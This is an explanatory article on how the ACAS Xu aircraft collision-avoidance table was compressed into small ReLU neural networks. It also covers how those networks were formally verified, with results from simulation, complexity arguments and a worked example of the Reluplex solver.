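# Formal verification of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance neural networks

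## What does ACAS Xu do, and what would it mean to prove a neural network safe?

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, part of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X family. It tracks nearby aircraft and, when one threatens to come too close, issues an advisory, such as a left turn at a given rate. The advisory comes from a lookup table, a very large grid of scores that engineers compute in advance by optimisation.

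The table for turns was too large for aircraft computers, so around 2016 researchers trained neural networks to imitate an early version of it. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) then used a computer to prove statements about those networks that hold for every input in a given range. Earlier tools had handled networks with 10 to 20 hidden nodes, whereas each of these has 300. The networks have been a standard test for proof tools ever since, and *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) credits the early work on them with starting the field of neural network verification.

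The networks come from a prototype and cover only its horizontal logic, which advises turns, whereas the full ACAS Xu also advises climbs and descents. The logic that manufacturers must follow is in a separate standard, numbered DO-386 by the American body RTCA and ED-275 by its European counterpart, EUROCAE. RTCA's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu)* appeared on 17 December 2020 and runs to 1,935 pages, including a volume for the algorithms. According to the scope text in the standards catalogue GlobalSpec, the standard defines ACAS Xu "at the prescriptive algorithm level", so manufacturers implement the given logic rather than designing their own. The catalogue still listed the 2020 edition as current in June 2026, and EUROCAE had a revision in draft with a target date of 30 June 2026.

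No fielded system appears to use a neural network in this role. The 2025 review, whose authors include developers of ACAS X, describes the logic as a table and the networks as research into compressing it. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, still describe a network-based version as on its way to certification. They also say the state spaces of the full standards are up to ten thousand times the size of the open-source research tables they worked with.

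### Why aircraft carry collision avoidance

An onboard collision-avoidance system is the last of several layers of protection. The first is airspace design, which assigns odd altitudes to eastbound flights and even ones to westbound flights. Air traffic controllers then keep aircraft three to five miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. The onboard system is for the final minute before a potential collision, when the other layers have failed.

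The United States came to require such a system after a series of accidents. A collision between two airliners over the Grand Canyon killed 128 people in 1956. Collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986 killed another 144 and 82. The following year, Congress passed a law requiring the system, and the first commercial units of the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) began flying in 1990. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has required the current generation, TCAS II, on large aircraft worldwide since 2003.

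*The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) describes how TCAS works. Once per second, TCAS sends a radio query to the transponders of nearby aircraft and works out their range, bearing and altitude from the replies. It then extends both flight paths in straight lines. If the paths come too close, the pilot hears "traffic, traffic" 20 to 48 seconds before the predicted collision and, if the threat persists, a command such as "climb, climb" 15 to 35 seconds before it. To choose the command, TCAS projects a standard climb and a standard descent, each with a five-second delay for the pilot to react, and takes the direction that gives more separation. It then picks the weakest manoeuvre in that direction that still gives enough separation. It never advises a turn, because its bearing measurements are too coarse to determine whether left or right is better.

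This usually works well. The 2025 review estimates that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and both crews obey. Its weakness is that it plans for a single predicted future. In 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend. The crew told to climb followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend instead, and the aircraft collided. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) points out that reversing the other aircraft's advisory would have prevented the accident, but the rules did not allow this in that situation. Engineers later added a rule for the case. By then TCAS had a complicated set of such rules, and changing any of them could affect the collision risk and the alert rate in ways that were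 hard to foresee. It also alerted too often. In some situations, more than 80% of alerts came during normal, safe procedures.

### From rules to a table of scores

ACAS X replaces the rules with a calculation. Its designers specify how aircraft tend to move and how bad various outcomes are, and a computer works out what the aircraft should do in each situation.

The framework is a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe a sequence of choices under uncertainty. It has four parts. A *state* describes where the two aircraft are and how they are moving at one moment. An *action* is something the system can do, here an advisory. A *transition model* gives the probability of each possible next state after an action, which allows for an intruder that accelerates at random or a pilot who responds late. A *cost* is a penalty for an undesirable event. The penalty is large for a near mid-air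 collision (NMAC), in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, and small for issuing, strengthening or reversing an alert.

The score of an advisory is the total cost to expect if the system issues it now and chooses as well as possible afterwards. For a state $s$ and an advisory $a$,

$$Q(s,a) = c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\min_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where $c$ is the immediate cost, $P$ the probability of reaching the next state $s'$, and the minimum stands for the best advisory available once there.

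Suppose an NMAC carries a penalty of 1,000 and an alert a penalty of 1. If flying on carries a 1% risk of an NMAC and turning reduces that to 0.2%, the expected penalty is 10 for flying on and 3 for turning, including 1 for the alert, so the system should alert. If the intruder is farther away and the risks are 0.05% and 0.01%, the expected penalties are 0.5 and 1.1, so an alert would be a nuisance even though it would make the flight slightly safer.

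The equation defines each score in terms of later scores, so the computer solves it backwards, a method called dynamic programming. It divides the possible situations into a finite grid, starts at the moment of potential collision, where the scores are known, and steps back one time slice at a time until every advisory in every grid state has a score. For an early vertical version, this took about ten minutes on a desktop computer, although the number of possible trajectories exceeds the number of particles in the universe.

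The results surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years. When two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, it can be best to wait a few seconds and see which one ends up higher, because an early alert may send the pilot the wrong way. In simplified examples, the best action just before a collision is no alert, since no manoeuvre can take effect in time. In the 2012 simulations, ACAS X had 47% less collision risk than TCAS and issued 40% fewer alerts. It did worse on approaches to parallel runways, where it issued 38% more advisories, because the designers had optimised its table for a model that did not include such approaches.

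ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, is meant to replace TCAS and issues the same vertical advisories. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* (2022) added ACAS Xa to the international rules. Many unmanned aircraft cannot climb or descend as quickly as an airliner, so ACAS Xu advises gentler climbs and descents and also advises turns.

### Seven numbers in, five advisories out

The prototype's horizontal table uses seven variables to describe an encounter between the aircraft carrying the system, the *ownship*, and the other aircraft, the *intruder*. The ranges below come from the widest property that Katz and colleagues posed in *Reluplex*. The last two rows list all the grid values.

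| Variable | Meaning | Values |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | distance from ownship to intruder | 0 to 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) |
| θ | direction of the intruder, measured from the ownship's heading | −180° to 180° |
| ψ | heading of the intruder, measured from the ownship's heading | −180° to 180° |
| v_own | speed of the ownship | 100 to 1,200 feet per second |
| v_int | speed of the intruder | 0 to 1,200 feet per second |
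| τ | time until the aircraft lose vertical separation | 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 seconds |
| a_prev | previous advisory | one of the five advisories |

The first five inputs describe the encounter as seen from above. The sixth, τ, summarizes the vertical situation in one number. A value of zero means the aircraft are already at conflicting altitudes, while 100 seconds means there is plenty of time. The previous advisory is included to keep the advice consistent, since reversing an advisory has its own drawbacks.

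There are five advisories. *Clear of conflict* means that no turn is necessary. *Weak left* and *weak right* ask for a turn of 1.5 degrees per second, *strong left* and *strong right* for 3.0. Even a strong turn needs half a minute to swing the aircraft through a right angle, so timing counts for a lot. In the networks the lowest score marks the best advisory, as a cost should. (Some papers on the table flip the sign and look for the highest.)

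Julian, Lopez and colleagues, in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, plot one simulated encounter in which an intruder crosses the ownship's path. Once per second, ACAS X estimates the state from its sensors, looks up the five scores and issues the best advisory. Because the sensors are noisy, the estimate consists of a few possible states with weights, and the system averages the scores over them. In this encounter, the table first gives a left turn, which would take the ownship in front of the intruder, but the turn starts too late. As the gap closes, the scores shift to favour a right turn to pass behind, but that also comes too late, and the encounter ends in an NMAC.

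A neural network trained on the same table also advises a left turn, but sooner, and the ownship passes safely in front. One encounter is not enough to tell whether the table or the network is better overall. It does show that a small difference in when an advisory first appears can decide the outcome, and that a network can copy the table almost perfectly and still behave differently in flight.

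### Testing a network and proving something about it

A neural network of the kind at issue is a long formula. Numbers enter at the input layer and pass through hidden layers to the output. Each hidden node multiplies the values from the layer before by fixed weights, adds them up with a constant, and applies the function ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. If $V_{i-1}$ holds the values of one layer, the next hidden layer is

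$$V_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_i V_{i-1} + B_i)$$

with $W_i$ the weights and $B_i$ the constants. "Feedforward" means that values only ever move towards the output. Training sets the weights, in this case so that the outputs come close to the scores in the table. Afterwards they stay fixed, and the same input always produces the same five scores.

A *property* is a statement that every input in some region produces an output that meets some condition. Take a toy network with one input x and two hidden nodes, which compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x). The output is their sum. One property of this network is that the output is at most 1 for every x between −1 and 1. Testing a thousand values would not prove this, even though all would pass, because there would still be untested values between them. A proof needs only two cases. If x is zero or more, the output is x, which is at most 1. If x is negative,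 the output is −x, which is also at most 1. Together, the two cases cover every input in the region.

Proofs about the ACAS Xu networks also rely on the fact that ReLU is a straight line on each side of zero. Each node can double the number of cases, so 300 nodes allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. The proof algorithms are designed to examine only a tiny fraction of them. A single input that violates a property, called a *counterexample*, proves that the property is false.

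Developers test collision-avoidance systems by simulating encounters drawn from a statistical model of real air traffic and counting how many end in an NMAC. Earlier certification work used 1.5 million simulated encounters. Unlike a proof, this testing gives an estimate of risk, but it is weak on rare failures. According to the 2025 review, an event with a probability of one in a billion takes billions of simulations to measure. A computer can inspect every entry in a table, about 120 million states in the prototype, but a network also accepts every value between those states.

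One property proved in *Reluplex* concerns an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying almost directly at the ownship, with the ownship at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. It requires that clear of conflict never have the best score. The aircraft close at about 1,940 feet per second, so even from 1,800 feet they are within 500 feet of each other in about 0.7 seconds. In that time, a strong turn changes the ownship's heading by only two degrees. If the aircraft are also at the same altitude, nothing the network outputs can prevent the NMAC. The property is a reasonable sanity check, since a network that failed it would be hard to trust elsewhere, but proving it does not prove that the aircraft miss each other.

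These properties are *open-loop*, meaning that each concerns a single evaluation of the network, from one input state to one set of scores. Safety in the ordinary sense is *closed-loop* because it depends on the whole flight. The system issues an advisory, the aircraft responds, the intruder may maneuver, and a second later the cycle repeats from a new state. Katz and colleagues made this clear in 2017 and left for future work whether following the networks' advisories actually avoids collisions.

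## How was the ACAS Xu table compressed into small networks?

The developers turned to neural networks because the table was too large to store on an aircraft. For the prototype's horizontal logic, dynamic programming produced hundreds of gigabytes of scores. The developers first made the table 180 times smaller by removing grid states in areas where the scores change smoothly. That left 600 million scores, five for each of 120 million states, which take up 2.4 GB at four bytes per score.

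An ordinary laptop can hold that much, but aircraft computers tend to be old because certifying a new one is slow and expensive. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) wanted logic that would run on computers already in service, and judged that anything under 120 MB would be small enough. Even the latest versions of one common flight management computer, from GE Aerospace, have only 512 MB, while ACAS X would need more than 4 GB, according to Christensen and colleagues.

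### Folding the table

Engineers had already shrunk an early table for ACAS Xa by exploiting the many states with identical scores and by storing each number in two bytes instead of four. The horizontal table was too large for these methods alone. In 2016, Julian and colleagues tried two other approaches.

The first method, called origami, uses the table's symmetry. A left turn in one encounter is worth about as much as a right turn in its mirror image, so the table contains many near-duplicates. Origami splits the table into 25 smaller ones, one for each pair of previous and current advisory, and keeps a single copy of those that match, either directly or as mirror images. A tolerance setting determines how similar two tables must be to match. At the strictest setting tested, the compressed table took up 813 MB and the best advisory changed in 0.34% of states. At the loosest, it took up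 173 MB, which was still too large, and the best advisory changed in 11.6% of states.

Julian and colleagues explained in 2018 that several standard methods also did not work well enough. Linear regression, which predicts each score as a weighted sum of the inputs, had a typical error about as large as the spread of the scores, so it was hardly better than always guessing the average. Support vector machines, another common way to fit data, take at least four times as long to train when the data doubles, which makes them impractical for 120 million states. Image compression would save storage, but the aircraft would have to unpack the whole table into memory to use it. Decision trees, which compute a score through a chain of yes-or-no comparisons, worked best of these, but even trees of up to 100 MB gave a different best advisory from the table in more than 6% of states.

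The second approach from 2016 was a neural network that took all seven variables as inputs. It had six hidden layers and about 600,000 parameters (weights and constants), which took up 2.4 MB, a thousandth of the table's size. Training took four days on four graphics processors, with 1,200 passes through the data. The network's best advisory differed from the table's in 2% of states.

### Keeping the best advisory on top

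Training reduces a *loss*, a number that measures how far a network's outputs are from the desired ones. The usual loss for predicting numbers, mean squared error, works badly here because the best two advisories often have nearly equal scores, so a tiny error can swap their order.

ACAS X needs the advisory scores to average over possible states and to combine the advice for several intruders, so training the network only to pick the best advisory would not have been enough. The network had to approximate the scores while still picking the same best advisory as the table.

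Their solution was an asymmetric loss, which penalises an error more heavily if it could change the best advisory. The 2016 and 2018 papers describe it in words and with a graph. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, give a formula for a slightly extended version. Let $e$ be the network's score for advisory $a$ in state $s$ minus the table's score, and let the highest score be the best. Then

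$$
\ell(s,a)=
\begin{cases}
c\,(N-1)\,(e^2+|e|) & \text{if } a \text{ is the best advisory and } e<0\\
c\,(e^2+|e|) & \text{if } a \text{ is not the best advisory and } e\ge 0\\
e^2 & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

where $N$ is the number of advisories and $c$ is a constant, which they set to 40. The first line covers a best advisory whose score comes out too low, and the second covers any other advisory whose score comes out too high. The factor $N-1$ is there because each state has one best advisory and $N-1$ others. The term $|e|$ is the extension, and it keeps up the pressure when the error is already small. If the lowest score is the best, the signs are reversed.

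Suppose the table gives the best advisory a score of 5.0 and the runner-up 4.8. One network outputs 5.15 and 4.65 for these scores, and another outputs 4.85 and 4.95. Each score is off by 0.15, so the squared errors add up to 0.045 for both networks, even though the second picks the wrong advisory. With five advisories, the asymmetric loss is still 0.045 for the first network but 34.5 for the second.

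The network kept 90–94% of the table's turn advisories with the asymmetric loss, compared with 72–74% with the ordinary loss. But the asymmetric loss helps preserve only the top-ranked advisory, not the order of the rest. In 24% of states, the network's top two advisories differed from the table's in identity or order, and in 38% the order of the five advisories differed somewhere. This does no harm when the system uses only the best advisory, but it might matter when the system averages scores over several possible states.

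If a system never needs the scores, it may be better to train the network to output only the best advisory. Christensen and colleagues did this with small networks for the vertical system they studied, and these networks typically made at most a tenth as many errors as networks trained on the scores. They describe their loss for the scores as mean squared error, so the result may not hold for the asymmetric loss.

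### From one network to 45

The single network was small and accurate but slow. In the 2018 measurements, it took 50 times as long as the table to compute an advisory. An encounter can involve up to 30 intruders, each with several possible states, so the system may need hundreds of evaluations in the one second between advisories. An aircraft's computer is also slower than the one in the laboratory.

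Julian and colleagues first tried pruning, which deletes the connections with the smallest weights. Image-recognition networks can lose 90% of their connections this way without performing worse. In the ACAS Xu network, the errors had doubled by the time 60% of the connections were removed, and the speedup would still have been too small.

The researchers succeeded by dividing the table into 45 slices and training a separate network on each. There is one slice for each combination of two of the table's seven variables, the time until loss of vertical separation, which has nine values, and the previous advisory, which has five. In flight, these two variables determine which network runs, and the other five are its inputs. Each network could be about 50 times smaller than the original, and only one has to run for each state. As a result, computing an advisory became 3% faster than with the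 table, while the total storage stayed about the same.

The networks that Katz and colleagues verified have five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 ReLU nodes each, and five outputs. The first hidden layer has 5 × 50 weights and 50 constants. Each of the next five has 50 × 50 weights and 50 constants, and the output layer has 50 × 5 weights and 5 constants. The total is

$$300 + 5 \times 2{,}550 + 255 = 13{,}305$$

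parameters per network, or 598,725 for all 45. At four bytes each they take up 2.4 MB, which fits the figure of under 3 MB that Katz and colleagues report.

The researchers split the network to make it faster, but the split also helped with verification. A proof tool can check one 300-node network at a time, instead of a single network with 45 times as many parameters.

### How the networks did in simulation

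The researchers tested whether the compressed logic still avoided collisions by simulating encounters with varied geometry and sensor noise. In 2016 they ran the single network through 1.5 million encounters, and in 2018 they ran sets of 45 networks through 10 million. They revised the table between the two rounds because it too often marked an encounter clear and then alerted again. The results of the two rounds are therefore not comparable.

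| Simulation | Logic | NMACs per 100,000 encounters | Alerts | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million encounters | Table | 15.5 | 55.5% | 0.74% |
| | Single network | 12.7 | 53.1% | 0.69% |
| 10 million encounters | Revised table | 14.7 | 67.1% | 2.70% |
| | First 45 networks | 18.5 | 56.7% | 4.75% |
| | Final 45 networks | 14.5 | 65.1% | 3.14% |

The single network beat the table on all three measures, but the first set of 45 networks had 25% more NMACs than the table it imitated. Julian and colleagues found two causes for the increase.

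The table's scores contain a sudden jump. If the system is already advising a turn, and the aircraft would pass within 4,000 feet of each other by flying straight on, the table penalises "clear of conflict" so that the alert does not end too early. The penalty stops abruptly at the edge of that region. A ReLU network is a continuous function, so it can only approximate the jump with a steep slope, which uses up capacity and worsens the fit elsewhere. Since a short formula determines where the penalty applies, the researchers removed the penalty from the training data and added it to the network's output afterwards.

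The other cause was a side effect of the asymmetric loss. ACAS X adjusts the table's scores in flight, for example to prevent a strong turn from ending too soon. These adjustments can change which of two advisories with similar scores is chosen, but the loss had pushed those scores apart, so the adjustments had less effect. The researchers fixed this by adding the adjustments to the table's scores before determining which advisory the loss should treat as best.

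With both changes, the networks had slightly fewer NMACs than the table. If all encounters counted equally, the totals would be 1,451 for the networks and 1,472 for the table, a difference too small to show that the networks were safer. The networks also reversed their advisories 16% more often than the table did. Overall, they seem to have matched the table.

The network can sometimes do better than the table it copies because its boundaries between advisories are smooth. The table has scores only at its grid points, and for any other state the system uses the scores at the nearest grid point, which makes the table's boundaries jagged. The smoother boundaries led the network to turn sooner in the crossing encounter described earlier. In an encounter from the 2018 paper, the network avoids an NMAC by turning the opposite way from the table.

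In the 2016 simulations, the network alerted less often than the table, but the encounters were mostly near misses, and Julian and colleagues cautioned that this might not hold in a broader mix of traffic. The networks simulated in 2018 also differed slightly from those that Katz and colleagues verified, with 45 nodes per layer instead of 50. A low average rate of NMACs does not rule out particular failures. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, later found encounters in which following the verified networks' advisories leads to a collision.

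### Why this is compression and not generalisation

Most machine learning models learn from a sample of the possible inputs. A network that recognises animals trains on some photographs and must then classify others, so its developers hold back part of their data to check that it has not just memorised the training photographs.

The table contains every state for which a correct answer exists, and the network can train on all of them. Memorising the data is normally a fault, but here it is the aim. Christensen and colleagues therefore use the entire table for training, validation and testing, and describe the task as compression of a known function. They can also count the errors instead of estimating them. The single network's best advisory differs from the table's in 2% of the 120 million states, or about 2.4 million.

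An aircraft is almost never exactly at a grid point, though, and the gaps can be wide. Irfan, Julian and colleagues applied the same method to an early table for ACAS sXu, the version for small unmanned aircraft, in *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*. That table has 41 values for the intruder's bearing. If they are evenly spaced, neighbouring values are nine degrees apart, or about 4,700 feet at a distance of 30,000 feet. The training data contains no bearings in between, so the network could match the table at two neighbouring points and still give a different advisory between them.

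To look for such cases, Irfan and colleagues grouped neighbouring states with the same best advisory into boxes. They used a proof tool to check whether the network gave that advisory everywhere inside each box in a random sample of about 1% of them, and found that sometimes it did not. Their networks were also less accurate at the grid points, matching the table in 94.4% of states.

The network is not necessarily wrong when it differs from the table between grid points. The table has no entry there, and the nearest entry is only an approximation, which is how the network could do better than the table in some simulated encounters. So comparing the two cannot establish whether the network behaves well between grid points. That requires defining good behaviour and checking it over a whole region, as Katz and colleagues did with their properties. Alternatively, rounding every input to a grid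 point first removes the gaps but brings back the jagged boundaries.

The networks can also give different outputs for the same direction. Bearings of −180° and 180° both mean that the intruder is directly behind, but they are at opposite ends of the input range, and nothing in a network's structure makes the two outputs agree. Christensen and colleagues suspect that this causes some of the errors in the horizontal networks they trained, and suggest replacing each angle with its sine and cosine as inputs.

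### HCAS and VCAS

Because parts of ACAS X were still in development and not public, Julian and Kochenderfer built two simplified systems and published them with the code for generating the tables and training the networks. HorizontalCAS (HCAS) is modeled on early versions of ACAS Xu and advises turns. VerticalCAS (VCAS) is modeled on ACAS Xa and advises climbs and descents. Much of the later research uses them in place of the real systems.

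HCAS fixes the two aircraft's speeds at 200 and 185 feet per second, so each network needs only three inputs: the distance, the bearing and the relative heading. There is one network for each combination of eight values of the time until loss of vertical separation and five previous advisories, which makes 40 networks. They take up 442 KB, compared with 40.6 MB for the table, and agree with the table in 97.9% of states.

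VCAS has nine possible advisories and nine networks, one for each previous advisory. Their inputs are the difference in altitude, the ownship's vertical speed and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. The networks match the table 94.9% of the time and reduce the storage from 1.22 GB to 103 KB. Part of that reduction comes from assuming that the intruder flies level, whereas the table has 39 values for the intruder's vertical speed. Christensen and colleagues worked with a version that restores the intruder's vertical speed as a fourth input.

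| | ACAS Xu prototype | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | 45 | 40 | 9 |
| Inputs | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Hidden layers | 6 of 50 nodes | 5 of 25 nodes | 5 of 25 nodes |
| Outputs | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Best advisory | lowest score | highest score | highest score |

The last row is easy to overlook when moving a property from one system to another. If clear of conflict must never be the best advisory, its score must never be the lowest in the ACAS Xu networks, but never the highest in HCAS. Anyone who copies the condition without reversing it will instead check that clear of conflict is never the worst advisory, which is a much weaker requirement.

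## How does Reluplex prove a property of a network?

Reluplex proves a property by searching for a counterexample and showing that none exists. Its name combines ReLU with simplex, a standard method for solving systems of linear equations and inequalities. Katz and colleagues extended simplex to handle ReLUs directly, so a solver could work on a whole 300-node network without simplifying it first.

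### Describing a counterexample

Reluplex starts from the constraints that any counterexample must meet. For the head-on property described earlier, a counterexample is an input in the property's region for which "clear of conflict" has the lowest of the five scores.

The region gives bounds for the five inputs. The condition on the scores becomes four inequalities, each requiring clear of conflict to score no higher than one of the other advisories. The remaining constraints describe the network. Each hidden node gets two variables. The *backward-facing* variable $b$ is the weighted sum the node receives from the previous layer, and the *forward-facing* variable $f$ is the value it passes to the next layer. A linear equation defines each $b$ and each output, and a ReLU constraint, $f=\max(0,b)$, connects each node's two variables. One ACAS Xu network requires 610 variables, 305 equations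 and 300 ReLU constraints.

If the solver finds values that meet every constraint, it reports SAT, short for satisfiable, and the five input values are a counterexample. If it proves that no such values exist, it reports UNSAT, and the property holds for every input in the region.

Some properties need more than one search. Suppose a property requires strong right to have the best (lowest) score. The property can fail in four ways, one for each other advisory that might score as low or lower. The solver can search for each separately, and the property holds if all four searches return UNSAT.

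The same approach covers some networks that use functions other than ReLU. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, uses the identity $\max(x,y)=\max(0,x-y)+y$ to build a small ReLU network that outputs the larger of two numbers. A solver for ReLUs can therefore handle layers that take a maximum, which are common in image recognition.

### Why the cases multiply

Without the ReLU constraints, the remaining constraints would form a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently even when it is large. A ReLU is linear on each side of zero but not across it, so each node has two possible states. It is either *active*, with $b\ge 0$ and $f=b$, or *inactive*, with $b\le 0$ and $f=0$. Choosing a state for every node turns the problem into a linear program.

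A network with $n$ nodes gives $2^n$ linear programs, or about $2\times10^{90}$ for 300 nodes. Solving them all at a billion per second would take more than $10^{73}$ years.

Some earlier methods avoided this by solving an easier problem. Katz and colleagues describe one that is limited to a region so small that no ReLU changes state inside it, which leaves a single linear program but covers very few inputs. Another checks a finite set of points instead of the whole region, so its guarantee holds only if nothing unusual happens between those points.

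Probably no method is fast for every network, because the verification problem is NP-complete. A problem is in the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in time that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, since a fast algorithm for any one of them would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists.

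To show that verification is this hard, Katz and colleagues turned a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. 3-SAT starts from a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", each with three terms, and asks whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true at once. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a ReLU network can do the logic with three formulas:

$$
\begin{aligned}
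\text{not } x &= 1-x\\
q_1 \text{ or } q_2 \text{ or } q_3 &= 1-\max(0,\;1-q_1-q_2-q_3)\\
\text{number of true clauses} &= y_1+y_2+\dots+y_n
\end{aligned}
$$

In the second formula, if all three terms are 0, the maximum is 1 and the result is 0. If at least one term is 1, the maximum is 0 and the result is 1. The network's output is the number of true clauses, so it can reach $n$ only if some choice makes all $n$ clauses true. A fast verifier could therefore solve 3-SAT by checking whether the output can reach $n$.

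This works only if every input is 0 or 1, whereas a network also accepts all the numbers in between. Katz and colleagues tried to exclude those numbers by adding a piece to the network for each input, which computes

$$\max(0,\;\varepsilon-x)+\max(0,\;x-1+\varepsilon)$$

for a very small $\varepsilon$, and requiring the result to be between 0 and $\varepsilon$. They claimed that only inputs close to 0 or 1 would pass. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, showed that every input between 0 and 1 passes. At $x=0.5$, for example, both terms are zero, and zero is an allowed result. This breaks the proof, because if every input is 0.5, the terms of every clause add up to 1.5 and every clause counts as true, even when the clauses contradict each other. Sälzer and Lange replaced the faulty piece with

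$$\max(0,\;\tfrac12-x)+\max(0,\;x-\tfrac12)-\tfrac12$$

and required the result to be exactly zero, which happens only at $x=0$ and $x=1$.

Sälzer and Lange also found a gap in the argument that the problem is in NP, though they never doubted the result itself. Katz and colleagues had used the counterexample as the proposed solution, since a computer can check it by running it through the network. But its inputs are real numbers, and the argument doesn't limit how many digits they need, so the check might not be quick. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list of which ReLUs are active, which a computer can check by solving a single linear program. According to them, a later version of the Katz paper repaired the faulty piece but left this gap.

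Their proof also shows that the difficulty comes from the number of ReLU nodes. If that number has a fixed limit, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, however large the rest of the network. Without a limit, it is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. It also stays NP-hard if all weights and constants come from just three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number. Simplifying the network's structure is therefore unlikely to make verification easy in general.

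NP-completeness concerns the worst case, though. A particular network and property may be much easier, and Reluplex relies on this.

### How simplex searches

Simplex is usually used to find the best solution to a linear program, such as the cheapest production plan. Reluplex needs only the first phase of the method, which finds any solution at all or shows that there is none.

Simplex keeps a current value and lower and upper bounds for every variable, along with a set of equations called the *tableau*. Each equation expresses one *basic* variable in terms of *non-basic* variables. The search starts with every variable at zero. The current values always satisfy the equations, but some may be outside their bounds, and simplex corrects these one at a time.

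Simplex does this with two operations. An *update* changes the value of a non-basic variable and recalculates the basic variables that depend on it. A *pivot* swaps a basic and a non-basic variable by rewriting an equation. For example, it can turn $z=x+2y$ into $x=z-2y$ and then substitute the new expression for $x$ in every other equation. An update cannot change a basic variable directly, so if one is out of bounds, simplex first makes it non-basic with a pivot and then corrects it with an update.

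The correction may push another variable out of bounds, which then needs its own correction. To prevent an endless loop, simplex needs a rule for choosing which variables to swap. Bland's rule, which always picks the lowest-numbered eligible variable, guarantees that the search ends but is slow in practice.

Simplex returns "no solution" when a basic variable is out of bounds and no other variable in its equation can be changed to bring it closer to the bound it violates. Suppose $z=x+y$ must be at least 5, but $x$ and $y$ are both at their upper bound of 2. Then $z$ can be at most 4, so the constraints contradict each other. The original problem has no solution either, because pivots rewrite the equations without changing which values satisfy them.

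### Letting a ReLU be wrong for a while

The two-node network used earlier to explain properties is also the running example in *Reluplex*. With two variables for each node and $y$ for the output, its equations are

$$b_1=x,\qquad b_2=-x,\qquad y=f_1+f_2$$

with $f_1=\max(0,b_1)$ and $f_2=\max(0,b_2)$. Katz and colleagues write that the output always equals the input, but these equations give the input's absolute value, so an input of −1 gives an output of 1. The two agree for inputs of zero or more, so the slip makes no difference to their example, which asks whether an input between 0 and 1 can give an output between 0.5 and 1.

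In the lecture slides *Verification of Machine Learning Programs*, Katz (2018) first applies plain simplex to this question, leaving out the ReLUs. Each node then passes on its sum unchanged, so the output is $x-x=0$ for every input, and simplex finds no solution. That is correct for the simplified equations but wrong for the network, where an input of 0.5 gives an output of 0.5.

Reluplex keeps the ReLU constraints but lets $b$ and $f$ disagree temporarily, just as simplex lets a variable be out of bounds temporarily. To set up the tableau, it gives each equation an extra variable that must end up at zero:

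$$a_1=b_1-x,\qquad a_2=b_2+x,\qquad a_3=y-f_1-f_2$$

The solver first uses the ordinary simplex operations to correct any variable that is out of bounds. Once all variables are within bounds, it looks for a ReLU node whose input $b$ and output $f$ don't satisfy $f=\max(0,b)$, and repairs it by changing one of them. For instance, if $b=-2$ and $f=3$, it can set $f$ to 0 or $b$ to 3. If both variables are basic, it must pivot first. The repair may push other variables out of bounds, and the solver corrects those before it checks the ReLUs again.

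The table follows the example from start to finish. The variables $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ are basic at the start.

| Step | x | b₁ | f₁ | b₂ | f₂ | y | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| Update y to 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a₃ is not 0 |
| Swap a₃ with f₁, set a₃ to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | f₁ should be max(0, b₁) = 0 |
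| Repair the ReLU by setting b₁ to 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | a₁ is not 0 |
| Swap a₁ with x, set a₁ to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | a₂ is not 0 |
| Swap a₂ with b₂, set a₂ to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |

In the last row, every variable is within its bounds and both ReLUs are correct, so the solver reports SAT with an input of 0.5. This input would be a counterexample to the property that the output stays below 0.5 for every input from 0 to 1. The solver found it without having to consider either ReLU's active and inactive states separately.

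Repairing one node can break another, and repairing that one can break the first again. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each node and, when the count reaches five, splits the problem into one case where the node is active and one where it is inactive. Katz and colleagues chose five by experiment. A solution to either case solves the whole problem, so the result is UNSAT only if neither case has a solution.

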